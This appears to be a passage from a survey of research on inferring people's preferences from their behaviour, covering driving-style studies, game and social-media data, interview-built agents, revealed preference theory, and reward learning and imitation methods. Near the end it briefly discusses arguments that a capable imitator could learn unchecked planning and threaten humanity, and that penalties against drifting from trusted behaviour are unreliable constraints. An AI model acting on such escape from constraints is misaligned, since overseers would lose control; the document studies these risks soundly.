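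### Short lists of goals

Success in these experiments depends heavily on the program having few goals to consider. It chose among three gems or five words in the puzzles with human players, and among three colours in the description game. In Lunar Lander, it had to find one number. Human observers often get similarly few options. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), 60 people moved a slider between two possible answers to judge what someone was trying to do with a set of blocks.

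A short list of possible goals can also make a program more confident than it should be. Suppose somebody wanders round the maze to explore it, but the program's list contains only the three gems. Their route has a probability of 1 in 1,000 if they want the red gem and 1 in 20,000 for each of the others. All three goals explain the route poorly, but the program will give the red gem a probability of 91 per cent because the three probabilities have to add up to 1. If the list also included exploring, with the same initial probability as each gem, and an explorer had a 1 in 20 chance of taking that route, the probability of the red gem would fall to 2 per cent.

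A longer list of possible goals makes the error model more important, because more goals can explain the same odd action. With three gems on different sides of a maze, a program can misunderstand how someone plans and still see which gem they are heading for. But it can't tell from the moves whether the gambit player enjoys attacks or overrates them, because both explanations lead to the same moves. Some recent research avoids the problem of mistakes. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) has a robot steer people into situations where their next action will be most informative, but it assumes that they always act rationally.

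An experiment could test the gambit question more directly. Researchers could pay one group of chess players for each win and a second group for wins plus a small bonus for each sacrifice. They could pay a third group only for wins, but give them exaggerated figures for how often sacrifices succeed. A program would then try to infer each player's group from their moves. The players would already differ in their tastes and beliefs, so the researchers would need to assign the groups at random and record some games beforehand. If the bonus and the exaggerated figures affected play equally, the program should be unable to tell the second and third groups apart until something changed, such as the third group learning the true odds.

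## Where behaviour and stated preferences differ

Outside an experiment, nobody assigns people their goals, so researchers usually check an inferred preference by asking the person. Driving allows an unusually direct comparison, because researchers can record how someone drives in a simulator, make that person a passenger in a car that drives the same way, and ask whether they like it.

### Riding in a copy of yourself

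Designers of self-driving cars have often assumed that aggressive drivers want aggressive cars and cautious drivers want cautious ones. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested this on 15 students in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* In the first session, each student drove a simulated route for 15 to 20 minutes, with tasks such as overtaking a slow car and turning left at traffic lights. In a later session, each student rode as a passenger through some of the same tasks in four cars. One car repeated the student's own driving and another repeated a different student's. The other two followed demonstrations of deliberately aggressive and deliberately defensive driving.

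Nobody told the students that one of the styles was theirs. In pilot tests, some people had recognised their own driving from braking mishaps, so the researchers adjusted the controls, changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings. They also scored every drive for defensiveness, using measurements such as speed in turns and distance from the car ahead.

On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Yet on each task, between 80 and 93 per cent of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and 46 to 67 per cent could not identify their own driving. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, but at only 0.40 with that of their actual driving.

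Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. But the correlation would look much the same if the students first decided which car they liked and then convinced themselves that they drove like that.

The preference for caution is also less general than the average suggests, and was clear in only two of the four tasks. In another, several students had driven more cautiously than the defensive car, and on average the students preferred a bolder style than their own. One of them complained that the car left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably", without realising that the driving was their own. Six of the 15 rated their own style highest, or tied for highest, in every task. The statistical test also treats about 60 choices by 15 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

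Even if the result holds, the students' preferences can be consistent, because someone can enjoy overtaking as a driver and hate it as a passenger. The recordings show how the students drive, and perhaps how they like to drive, but the researchers asked how they like to be driven. A car that copied their driving perfectly would still not have driven some of them the way they wanted.

### Is it the style or the wobbles?

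The closest replication is by Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*. They asked people to drive a simulated country road, supposedly to get to know the route, and secretly recorded them. The 32 people who finished the study (ten others dropped out with motion sickness) then rode through a replay of their own drive and three computer-controlled styles. The computer set the speed even when people drove, so the styles differed mainly in how far the car cut corners and how much room it gave oncoming lorries.

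| Style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.3 | 3.95 |
| Always in the centre of the lane | 7.9 | 3.89 |
| The person's own drive | 7.0 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.7 | 3.04 |

Only 18 per cent clearly recognised their own drive, and 23 per cent saw no resemblance at all.

However, participants may have rated their own drive lower because it was clumsy. Half of them had never driven in a simulator, and the replay reproduced every unsteady correction they had made, while a program steered the other cars smoothly. The car that just held the centre of the lane also scored above the replay on average, although few people drive like that. If unsteady steering lowered the replay's ratings, participants were rejecting their lack of skill, not necessarily their style. A fairer test would use a controller that drives smoothly but follows each person's typical habits.

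*MAVERIC* (Schrum, Sumner and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that learns from a person's driving how fast to go, how closely to follow and when to change lanes, but leaves the steering to a conventional controller. It can also make this copy of the person's style more aggressive or more cautious. Of the 24 people who rode in all the versions, more than 20 per cent preferred the aggressive version to the plain copy, and more than 25 per cent preferred the cautious one. The group showed no general preference for caution. Conscientious people tended to rate the cautious version more highly, and people who described themselves as fast drivers tended to favour the aggressive one. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and with so many correlations among 24 people, some could be due to chance.

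Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people adjust the automated car themselves. The resulting driving was slower and smoother than their own, kept closer to the centre of the lane and left more distance to the car ahead. Some of the smoothness and centring may come from the controller, which would probably steer more steadily than a person whatever the settings. The paper also reports that people's automated and manual styles were often "inversely related", but the fastest drivers didn't necessarily choose the slowest settings. The same result would appear if everyone shifted towards caution and the researchers measured each drive from the average of all drives, because most people's manual and automated drives would then fall on opposite sides of that average.

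### When people do want their own style

In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (2023), Vasile, Seitz and colleagues had 42 Mercedes-Benz employees drive on a real German motorway. The employees drove normally for the first half of the route and demonstrated how they would want an automated car to drive for the second. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their normal driving averaged 0.38 and their demonstrations 0.36, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

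They then rode in a car that drove much more defensively, at an average of 0.18. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 named that car's style as one they would like, alone or with others. Many people who had demonstrated hardly any extra caution therefore accepted a good deal of it as passengers. Old habits may have guided their demonstrations. Basu and colleagues had already warned that people might be unable to demonstrate the style they want as passengers. *PECAN* (Nemlekar, Ramirez Sanchez and Losey, 2024) lets people click on a style instead of demonstrating it.

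People's own driving style still affected how comfortable they felt on the motorway. Employees who normally drove much like the defensive car found it more comfortable than the faster drivers did (2.26 against 1.83, on a scale up to 3), though they didn't find it safer. Two simulator studies had similar results. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Personalised Autonomous Vehicles to Influence User Trust*, found that 36 drivers judged a car more reliable when it adapted to their speed, acceleration and habits. Peng, Wei and Solernou (2025), in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, found that people were more comfortable when the car's speed, position in the lane and other movements were closer to their own.

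These results are compatible with a preference for caution. Suppose three people drive at 100, 115 and 130 kilometres an hour and want automated cars that go at 95, 109 and 123. Each would prefer a car based on their own driving to one based on somebody else's, but an exact copy would be too fast for all three. Their driving predicts the order of their preferred speeds well, but someone still has to ask them how much slower the car should go.

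The difference between how people drive and how they want to be driven may not be stable either. *Should my automated car drive as I do?* compares how fast people would drive in various conditions with how fast they would want an automated car to go. Overall, people wanted the car to go slightly slower than they would, but those who trusted automated cars most wanted almost exactly their own speed. If trust explains the difference, the preference for a slower car could fade as people get used to being driven.

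### Self-reported motives in a video game

People have more varied reasons for playing games than for changing lanes. In *Your Gameplay Says It All*, Melhart, Azadvar and colleagues (2019) tried to predict what players of *Tom Clancy's The Division*, an online shooting game, would report about their motivation. Players answered 24 questions from the game's publisher, Ubisoft, about competence (a sense of mastery), autonomy (freedom to make meaningful choices), relatedness (connection with others) and presence (absorption in the game's world). After the researchers removed faulty and extreme records, 298 of the 443 players remained.

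The program received 30 facts about each player's behaviour over a long period, including hours spent in groups, missions completed and time spent hunting other players. It compared players in pairs and predicted, for example, which of the two had reported feeling more competent. It was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paper's summary highlights figures of 92 to 94 per cent, but these come from the best of ten test groups, each of about 30 players. The researchers also left out pairs whose scores differed by less than 10 per cent, which would have been the hardest to rank.

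Eighty per cent is still an impressive result for a program that had no access to the questionnaires of the players it was tested on. Surprisingly, players who had reached the top level unusually early were common among the ten with the lowest predicted competence. Melhart and colleagues suggest that these players were rushing through the game, though someone who looked only at the recordings might have taken their speed for mastery.

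But these correlations only compare different players. If sociable people both join more groups and report more connection with others, hours in groups would predict which players feel more connected, even if no player feels more connected in weeks with more group play. The data can't show whether this is the case because it has only one record and one questionnaire for each player, collected independently. Melhart and colleagues propose following players over several sessions and questioning them each time, which would show whether changes in a person's play go with changes in their answers.

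Even a perfect ranking wouldn't reveal what a player wants. The program compares Anna's sense of competence with Ben's, but it doesn't compare how much Anna cares about competence and how much she cares about company. The questions also concern what players get from the game, which may not be why they play. Anna could feel very competent but log in only to see her friends.

### Posts that get a reaction

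Social media companies infer what people want from their behaviour on a much larger scale. Before Twitter became X, its ranking algorithm favoured posts that it predicted users would like, reply to or otherwise engage with. When outsiders find such a feed full of angry posts, its defenders can answer that the algorithm has merely learned what users want. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes this as a common criticism of audits that use automated accounts, since those accounts have no preferences of their own.

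In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked Twitter users about posts from two feeds, one chosen by Twitter's algorithm and one that showed the newest posts first. The algorithm's feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked for them.

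This can happen even when the algorithm predicts behaviour accurately. A user's reply to an infuriating post is good evidence of what makes them reply, but it is a mistake to read it as a request for more. A program that predicted replies better might find even more infuriating posts, taking the feed further from what the user wants.

Users may describe the people they would like to be, and get bored with a feed built to match. Ratings of individual posts can't show whether they would keep using it. Milli and colleagues explored ranking posts by users' stated preferences. This reduced anger, partisanship and hostility to opponents, but risked showing people more posts that agreed with what they already believed. Someone who says they value hearing other views but gives a low rating to every post they disagree with has stated two conflicting preferences, and data on their clicks can't show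 which to follow.

### Agents built from interviews

The copies described so far learned from actions, whereas Park and colleagues, as Hanna describes it, gave language models the interview and survey answers of 1,052 people so that each resulting agent could respond as one of them. They then tested the agents on attitudes, personality measures, economic games and experiments. On survey questions the agents hadn't seen, those built from both interviews and surveys matched the participants' answers 86 per cent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later.

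This doesn't mean that the agents got 86 per cent of the answers right. The score divides how often the agent agrees with the person by how often the person agrees with themselves when they answer again two weeks later. If someone repeats 80 per cent of their answers and the agent matches 69 per cent, the score is

0.69 / 0.80 ≈ 86 per cent.

The division makes sense, because an agent shouldn't lose marks for failing to match answers that the person wouldn't repeat. But it means that scores can exceed 100 per cent. If someone answers "yes" to a type of question 80 per cent of the time, more or less at random, their two sets of answers will agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An agent that always answers "yes" will match 80 per cent of their answers and score 118 per cent (0.8 ÷ 0.68).

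The score also includes whatever an agent could get right without knowing the person. If the most popular answer to each question is right for 60 per cent of people, an agent that always gives it will score 0.60 / 0.80 = 75 per cent. As with the chess models, the relevant measure of individuality is the improvement over a good model of people in general.

*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025) put similar agents to a harder test. Across 19 studies and 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their agents' was only about 0.2. Giving popular answers doesn't raise this correlation, which depends on predicting how people differ. The study used different agents from those Park and colleagues built, and the two measures aren't comparable, so the results don't contradict each other. But the gap shows how much a high score can depend on what people have in common. The agents'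 answers also varied less than the people's, as one would expect if the agents tended to give average answers.

An agent of this kind also reproduces its subject's mistaken beliefs about themselves. If someone built agents from interviews with the driving students, each agent would presumably describe the driver the student believed they were. Its answers could match the student's almost perfectly and still predict the student's actual driving poorly. The economic games matter among the tests because people have to make choices in them, not just describe themselves.

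### What counts as a preference

All these studies assume that a preference is more than a pattern in a person's choices. Revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, starts from the choices alone. If a shopper buys A when they could have afforded B, the purchase reveals that they prefer A to B. If they later buy B when they could have afforded A, the two purchases contradict each other. Economists can look for such contradictions without asking about anyone's feelings. The mathematician and economist Sydney Afriat later proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no contradictions, including indirect ones that run through a chain of purchases, some sensible set of preferences fits it exactly.

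On the strictest reading, a preference is only a summary of choices, so a copy that made every choice as the person would make it would capture everything there is to know about the person's preferences. This reading also leaves no gap to explain between how the students drive and how they like to be driven, because they prefer one style as drivers and another as passengers.

This view has two strengths. People usually give something up when they make a choice and often give up nothing when they answer a question, so they have more reason to choose carefully than to answer carefully. The view also protects people from experts who claim to know what they want better than they do. But it cannot account for mistakes. It implies that the person in Steinhardt and Evans's example preferred to walk to a closed café, so an assistant that applied it literally would have no reason to tell them the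 opening hours.

Most economists use a looser version, in which choices are evidence of preferences once we make assumptions about what people believe. This version allows for mistakes, but it brings back the problem of telling a taste from a false belief, as with the sacrifice.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the strict version in a series of essays that began in 1973. In one of his examples, a guest is offered a fruit basket with a single apple in it and politely takes nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Manners explain the difference, though the behaviour looks contradictory because the guest chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second.

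Sen's other main argument is that people sometimes act from duty, which he called commitment, even when this leaves them worse off and they don't expect to feel better for it. A theory that gives each person a single ranking of options treats what they enjoy, what is good for them and what they feel obliged to do as the same thing. To tell these apart, an observer has to know the reasons for the choice. Sen thought economists overestimated how hard it is to ask people about their reasons and underestimated how hard it is to infer preferences from choices.

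A defender of revealed preference can answer the apple example by describing the options more finely. Taking the last apple is different from taking one of two, so the guest never chose between the same things twice. But no two situations are exactly alike, so with fine enough descriptions nobody could ever contradict themselves, and the theory would fit any behaviour. To avoid this, the observer must know that the guest cares whether the apple is the last one but not what colour the bowl is. The guest's choice doesn't show this, but the observer could ask.

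The stronger reply to Sen is that answering a question is also behaviour, and it needs interpreting as much as a purchase does, because people answer for reasons of their own. A buyer who tells a seller the most they would pay has a reason to understate it. People may also, less deliberately, give answers that make them look good, which Haselberger and colleagues mention as a risk when drivers describe their own style.

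People can also be mistaken about themselves. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. People also sometimes form an opinion only when asked for one. When George Bishop and colleagues asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", about a third gave an opinion on it.

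These findings give more reason to doubt some statements than others. The shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen, and the driving students were wrong about how they drove. An outsider can check both kinds of claim and has good reason to distrust them. There is much less reason to doubt a passenger who says that a ride was frightening. People can misjudge the causes of their behaviour and still be the best available source on how something feels, though not necessarily on how they will feel about it next year.

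A person may sometimes have no settled preference for either method to find. In experiments that began in the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets of similar value. One was very likely to win a small amount, and the other had a lower chance of winning a larger amount. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. An accurate copy of these people would prefer the safer bet if it were trained on their choices and the riskier bet if it were trained on their prices.

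## Evidence that can be added to demonstrations

When a person's choices conflict with the prices they assign, collecting more of either won't settle what the person wants. New evidence helps if the rival explanations predict different results. For the gambit player, a learner could observe what the player does after learning the odds, which of two outcomes they prefer, how they correct the copy, and what they say when asked.

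### Choices made with better information

As in the earlier example, showing the player the true odds can expose a false belief if the player trusts the figures. But the test also assumes that the researcher's figure is more accurate than the player's own estimate. Suppose the sacrifice wins 45 per cent of the time on average but 60 per cent against opponents who panic, and the player can recognise such opponents. This player will carry on as before after seeing the average, and the researcher will record a taste for attacking in someone who wants only to win. Habit could lead the researcher to the same mistake. If the researcher displays the odds beside the board at every move instead of mentioning them once before the game, habit becomes a less likely explanation, but it remains possible.

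### Comparisons between outcomes

A researcher could show the player two games, one won by a sacrificial attack and one by quiet play, and ask which they would rather have played. Because both games are already won, an exaggerated idea of how often attacks succeed shouldn't affect the answer. With the numbers used earlier (β = 20 and a taste worth 0.10), the player who enjoys attacking would pick the attacking win 88 per cent of the time, compared with half the time for the player with the false belief.

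This assumes that people judge a finished game by the same values that guide their play, which may not be true. Someone can admire a brilliant attack but hate the tension of playing one, much as some of the driving students disliked being driven the way they drove.

### Corrections of the copy

The player could also watch the copy play and take back any move they disagreed with. In DAgger, the demonstrator says what they would have done, whereas here the player says what the copy should do, so they can correct their own bad habits as well as the copy's errors. If the copy leaves a bishop undefended as often as the player does, and the player takes the move back every time, the takebacks show that the player doesn't want to lose bishops.

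Corrections can therefore show that a frequent slip isn't a preference. They can't separate a taste from a false belief, because a player who likes the sacrifice and one who wrongly thinks it is sound would both leave it uncorrected. The learner also has to assume that the player approves of any move they leave uncorrected, when they may not have noticed it. And the player has to know whether they are correcting for likeness or quality, because a move they "would never play" might still be a good one.

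### Direct questions

Researchers can ask a player about a belief directly instead of inferring it from behaviour. If the player says that the sacrifice wins 55 per cent of the time, anyone with the game records can check the figure. Asking how often the sacrifice wins is safer than asking why they play it, because people explain their own choices poorly. As with the position ratings in the four-in-a-row game, an accurate answer would be evidence that the player doesn't hold a false belief, assuming they act on that figure at the board.

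People can also choose the style they want directly. Nemlekar and colleagues train a program to arrange styles on a map, using demonstrations, some of which people have labelled as similar in style. The user clicks on a point and the robot applies that style to every task. This removes the need to infer a preference from behaviour, but it assumes that the user wants the same style in every task. The driving students' preference for caution was clear in only two of four tasks, so a passenger might need to choose different styles for different tasks.

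### One formula for different signals

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose a way to combine such signals. They treat each one as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. They had robots in mind, but the idea carries over to chess:

| What the person does | What they could have chosen | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
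| Plays a game | Every way of playing it | The game they played |
| Compares two games | Either game | The game they preferred |
| Corrects a move | Every change they could have made | The copy's game with that change |
| Switches the copy off | Stopping it or letting it continue | The game up to that point and nothing after |
| Gives an instruction | Everything they might have said | Any game that fits the instruction |

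The probability that the person chooses option c from the set C is

P(c | r, C) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ e^(β r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The function ψ, called the grounding, turns an option into the behaviour it stands for, as in the last column of the table. The reward function r then gives that behaviour a value, averaged if there are several possibilities. With two options, this is the same formula that described the gambit player's choice between the sacrifice and the safe move.

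The meaning of a signal depends on what else the person could have said or done. If someone tells a robot "Do not go into the water", the robot can obey by standing still, but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The kind of signal can also be informative, since someone who switches a robot off has decided that a small correction wouldn't be enough. But the learner usually has to guess what the person's options were, and a wrong guess can distort the inferred reward.

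The learner combines signals by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of signal. The separate values can account for someone who compares games carefully but plays them carelessly, though not for a false belief, which pushes a person's moves consistently in one direction.

Suppose the misinformed player faces the usual sacrifice 100 times and plays it 73 times. The player also compares 20 pairs of won games and picks the attacking win 10 times. If the learner assumes that the player knows the odds and has β = 20 throughout, the reward that best fits all 120 choices includes a taste for attacking worth about 0.08, when the true value is 0. If the learner adds a term for misjudged odds that affects moves but not comparisons, the best fit to the same choices has a taste of 0 and a misjudgement of 0.10, both correct.

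The formula can include such a term, because ψ can map the sacrifice to the results the player expects instead of its actual results. But the designer has to think of including it. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

### Demonstrations followed by comparisons

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) tests DemPref, a program that uses demonstrations to form a rough estimate of what a person wants, then refines it by repeatedly asking which of two robot movements the person prefers. A demonstration covers many aspects of the task at once, while each choice provides at most one bit of information.

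They first tried this on simulated people with known reward functions. Without a demonstration, it took 30 comparisons in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 with a robot arm to match the estimate from one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons. With the robot arm, which is hard to demonstrate well, starting from three demonstrations worked less well than starting from one, because poor demonstrations made the program more confident in a wrong estimate.

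Then 15 people trained a real robot arm to reach a target while staying low and avoiding a box. Each person used one system that learned from five demonstrations and another, DemPref, that learned from one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the robot did the task better with DemPref, and said they would rather use DemPref again (p < 0.05 for both). The robot that learned only from demonstrations sometimes didn't reach for the target, because it had put too much weight on avoiding the box. People didn't find DemPref easier to use, though, partly because it took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison.

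People also have to be able to answer the questions. Asking whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles an hour splits the possibilities neatly, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart. Bıyık and colleagues therefore developed a way of choosing questions that accounts for how sure the person is likely to be of the answer, and participants found these questions easier.

These results show that comparisons can make up for clumsiness. Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, but judging a movement doesn't require steering. The experiment provides little evidence about tastes and false beliefs, because the researchers told everyone what the goal was. The simulated people also answered according to the choice model that the program assumed. A harder test would be to give the demonstrators a mistaken belief about the task and check whether the comparisons corrected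 it.

### Better results in the same style

A coach or a game company might not need a full account of what a player wants, only a copy that plays like the player and wins more often.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement with Style-Specific Demonstrations*, start from PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. A program plays, raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, lowers the probability of the others, and limits the size of each change. Their version mixes in the demonstrator's games:

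L = 0.05 L(demonstrator's games) + 0.95 L(program's own games),

where L is the usual PPO objective. They keep only the demonstrator's games with a positive total reward. Nothing in this objective fixes the style. The recorded games just keep pulling the program back towards the demonstrator's more successful behaviour.

They measure style by the total variation distance that Hanna used for openings and results, here taken between the two policies in each situation and averaged over many situations. The demonstrators were all bots:

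| Game | Demonstrator's success | Mixed objective | Plain PPO | Distance, mixed | Distance, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 40.8% | 42.8% | 43.4% | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Maze | 92.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% | 0.471 | 0.509 |
| Mahjong | 43.7% | 51.1% | 36.7% | 0.297 | 0.678 |

In mahjong, the mixed objective produced a stronger player than either the demonstrator or plain PPO, and its play was much closer to the demonstrator's than plain PPO's was. The trade-off between style and strength was clearer in blackjack, where doubling the share of demonstrator games reduced the distance from the demonstrator to 0.093 but also lowered the win rate to 42.1 per cent. In the maze, most of the style disappeared. The demonstrator always followed the right-hand wall, a slow way to find an exit, and the improved program kept only a slight preference for right turns.

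An average distance can also miss the habit that matters most. Suppose one position in 50 allows the gambit, and the player plays it 40 per cent of the time in those positions. A copy that never plays the gambit, but is otherwise identical, has an average distance of only 0.4 / 50 = 0.008. A related technique, common in language models, penalises a program for moving too far from a copy of trusted behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't a reliable constraint when the copy is a prediction of what the trusted person would do.

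Petitbois, Portelas and Lamprier (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning of High-Quality Behaviors Under Robust Style Alignment*, define style explicitly instead. They write rules that label short stretches of behaviour, for example as slow, medium or fast. Their program then learns from recordings how much each action helps to produce the requested label (its style advantage, A) and how much it helps with the task (its task advantage, B). It copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high value of

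A + σ(A) B,

where σ(A) rises from 0 to 1 as A increases. The task therefore counts for little when an action would damage the style. Compare an action with A = −2 and B = 5 with another that has 1 for both. Simple addition favours the first, by 3 to 2. The formula gives −1.4 and 1.7, so the program prefers the second.

They tested the method on a simulated running robot whose task was to run fast without wasting effort. The style score is the percentage of the time that the robot showed the requested label, averaged over labels for speed, posture and the height of its feet:

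| What the program put first | Style | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Style, ignoring the task | 78.9 | 50.6 |
| Style, then the task | 77.8 | 58.0 |
| The task, then style | 41.8 | 84.6 |

The second row is a real improvement, with better running and almost no loss of style. Going further lost most of the style, since a clone that ignores the request scores 30. Some of this conflict is unavoidable because a robot can't run both slowly and fast. With recordings cut into shorter pieces, even putting style first lowered the style score from 78.0 to 60.8 while raising the task score from 47.0 to 70.0. These recordings also came from artificial agents, so neither study has tried to improve a particular person's play.

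### Which habits count as style

Someone using these methods on the gambit player would have to decide whether the losing sacrifice is part of the style or something to improve. If the player enjoys attacking, a copy that stops sacrificing has lost what the player cared about. But the player may instead overrate the attack, and then keeping the sacrifice preserves a mistake.

With labels, the designer decides whether to protect the sacrifice when writing the rules. A rule that detects attacks on the king would protect it, and a rule that detects the choice of opening might not. With the mixed objective, the outcome depends mostly on the reward. Discarding the player's lost games would barely change the habit. If the sacrifice wins 45 per cent of the time and the safe move 50, ignoring draws, a player who sacrifices in 73 per cent of all games does so in 71 per cent of the games they win.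 But the program's own games make up 95 per cent of the objective and are rewarded only for winning, so training on them shifts the program towards the safe move, which is the right change only if the player wants nothing but to win.

With both methods, somebody has to decide what the player wants when choosing the labels or the reward. Christiano describes this difficulty in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, and the extra evidence can help with it. For example, if a player prefers attacking wins to quiet ones, that is a reason to keep the copy's attacks. Its blunders should probably be removed if the player keeps taking them back.

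### Imitation first, preferences second

Large language models usually learn first by imitating text and then by adjusting to people's preferences. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied the same sequence to Bleeding Edge, a team fighting game. They first trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play, using only what appears on the screen. Players start each match by running to one of three jump pads that launch them onto the main island. The imitation agent reached a pad 56 per cent of the time, which rose to 89 per cent after further training on 300 successful runs, 100 to each pad.

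The researchers then ranked the agent's runs, placing runs to a chosen pad first, runs to another pad second and failures last, with faster runs ranked higher within each group. A second network learned to predict these rankings, and after training on about 100 comparisons it agreed with over 90 per cent of new ones. The agent then practised for about a day of game time, with the second network's scores as its reward, and learned to go consistently to the left-hand pad.

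The right-hand pad was harder, and the agent reached it only about 40 per cent of the time after the same amount of practice, because it almost never went there from starting points on the right. Half of the starting points are on that side, but only 1 per cent of its earlier successful runs to the right-hand pad had begun there. Training it first on the best-ranked fifth of its runs solved the problem. A copy of one person could have the same difficulty, since preferences can't easily strengthen a behaviour that the copy hardly ever shows.

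A rule rather than a person produced these preferences, so the experiment shows that an imitation agent can learn to satisfy a known preference, but not whether anyone could discover an unknown one this way. The adjusted agent also lost some of the players' judgement, because it goes to the same pad every time instead of choosing partly by where its opponents are, as people do.

### The case for stopping at imitation

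All these additions require somebody to decide what counts as a mistake. Imitation avoids this source of error, because a learner can predict the gambit player's moves without anyone judging whether they come from a taste for gambits or a false belief about them.

An imitator that may predict wrongly can ask for help when it is unsure. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that is designed to underestimate the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to consult the demonstrator. Suppose one plausible model of the player gives the sacrifice 40 per cent and the safe move 60, while another gives them 30 and 70. Taking the lower figure for each, the imitator sacrifices 30 per cent of the time, plays safe 60 per cent of the time and asks the player in the remaining 10 per cent. The requests quickly become rarer as it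 learns. Earlier guarantees applied to settings that restart, as chess does with each new game, but the paper's guarantees also cover settings where a single error could change everything that follows. Like DAgger, the method needs a demonstrator who is available to answer.

Some researchers also favour imitation because they expect a copy of a person to be about as safe as the person. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to six arguments that a very capable imitator could threaten humanity. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* raises a similar worry. Because people plan ahead, an imitator may learn to plan too, and it might do so without the person's limits, such as how far ahead they look. The post allows that small errors in imitation may be harmless. The worry is another form of the identifiability problem, since two planners can act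 the same way in every recorded situation and differently in a new one.

The main drawback of stopping at imitation is that the copy keeps the person's mistakes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, apart from gains in speed and consistency. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says there is no reason to expect pure imitation to exceed the abilities of the people it copies. The chess model that outplayed the players it imitated is fairly consistent with this, because it did so by averaging away errors that few of them shared.

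Copying a player's mistakes is useful for some purposes. Someone preparing to face the gambit player needs a practice opponent that makes the same unsound sacrifices. But an assistant that copied those mistakes while acting on the player's behalf would keep making sacrifices that the player might drop after seeing the odds.
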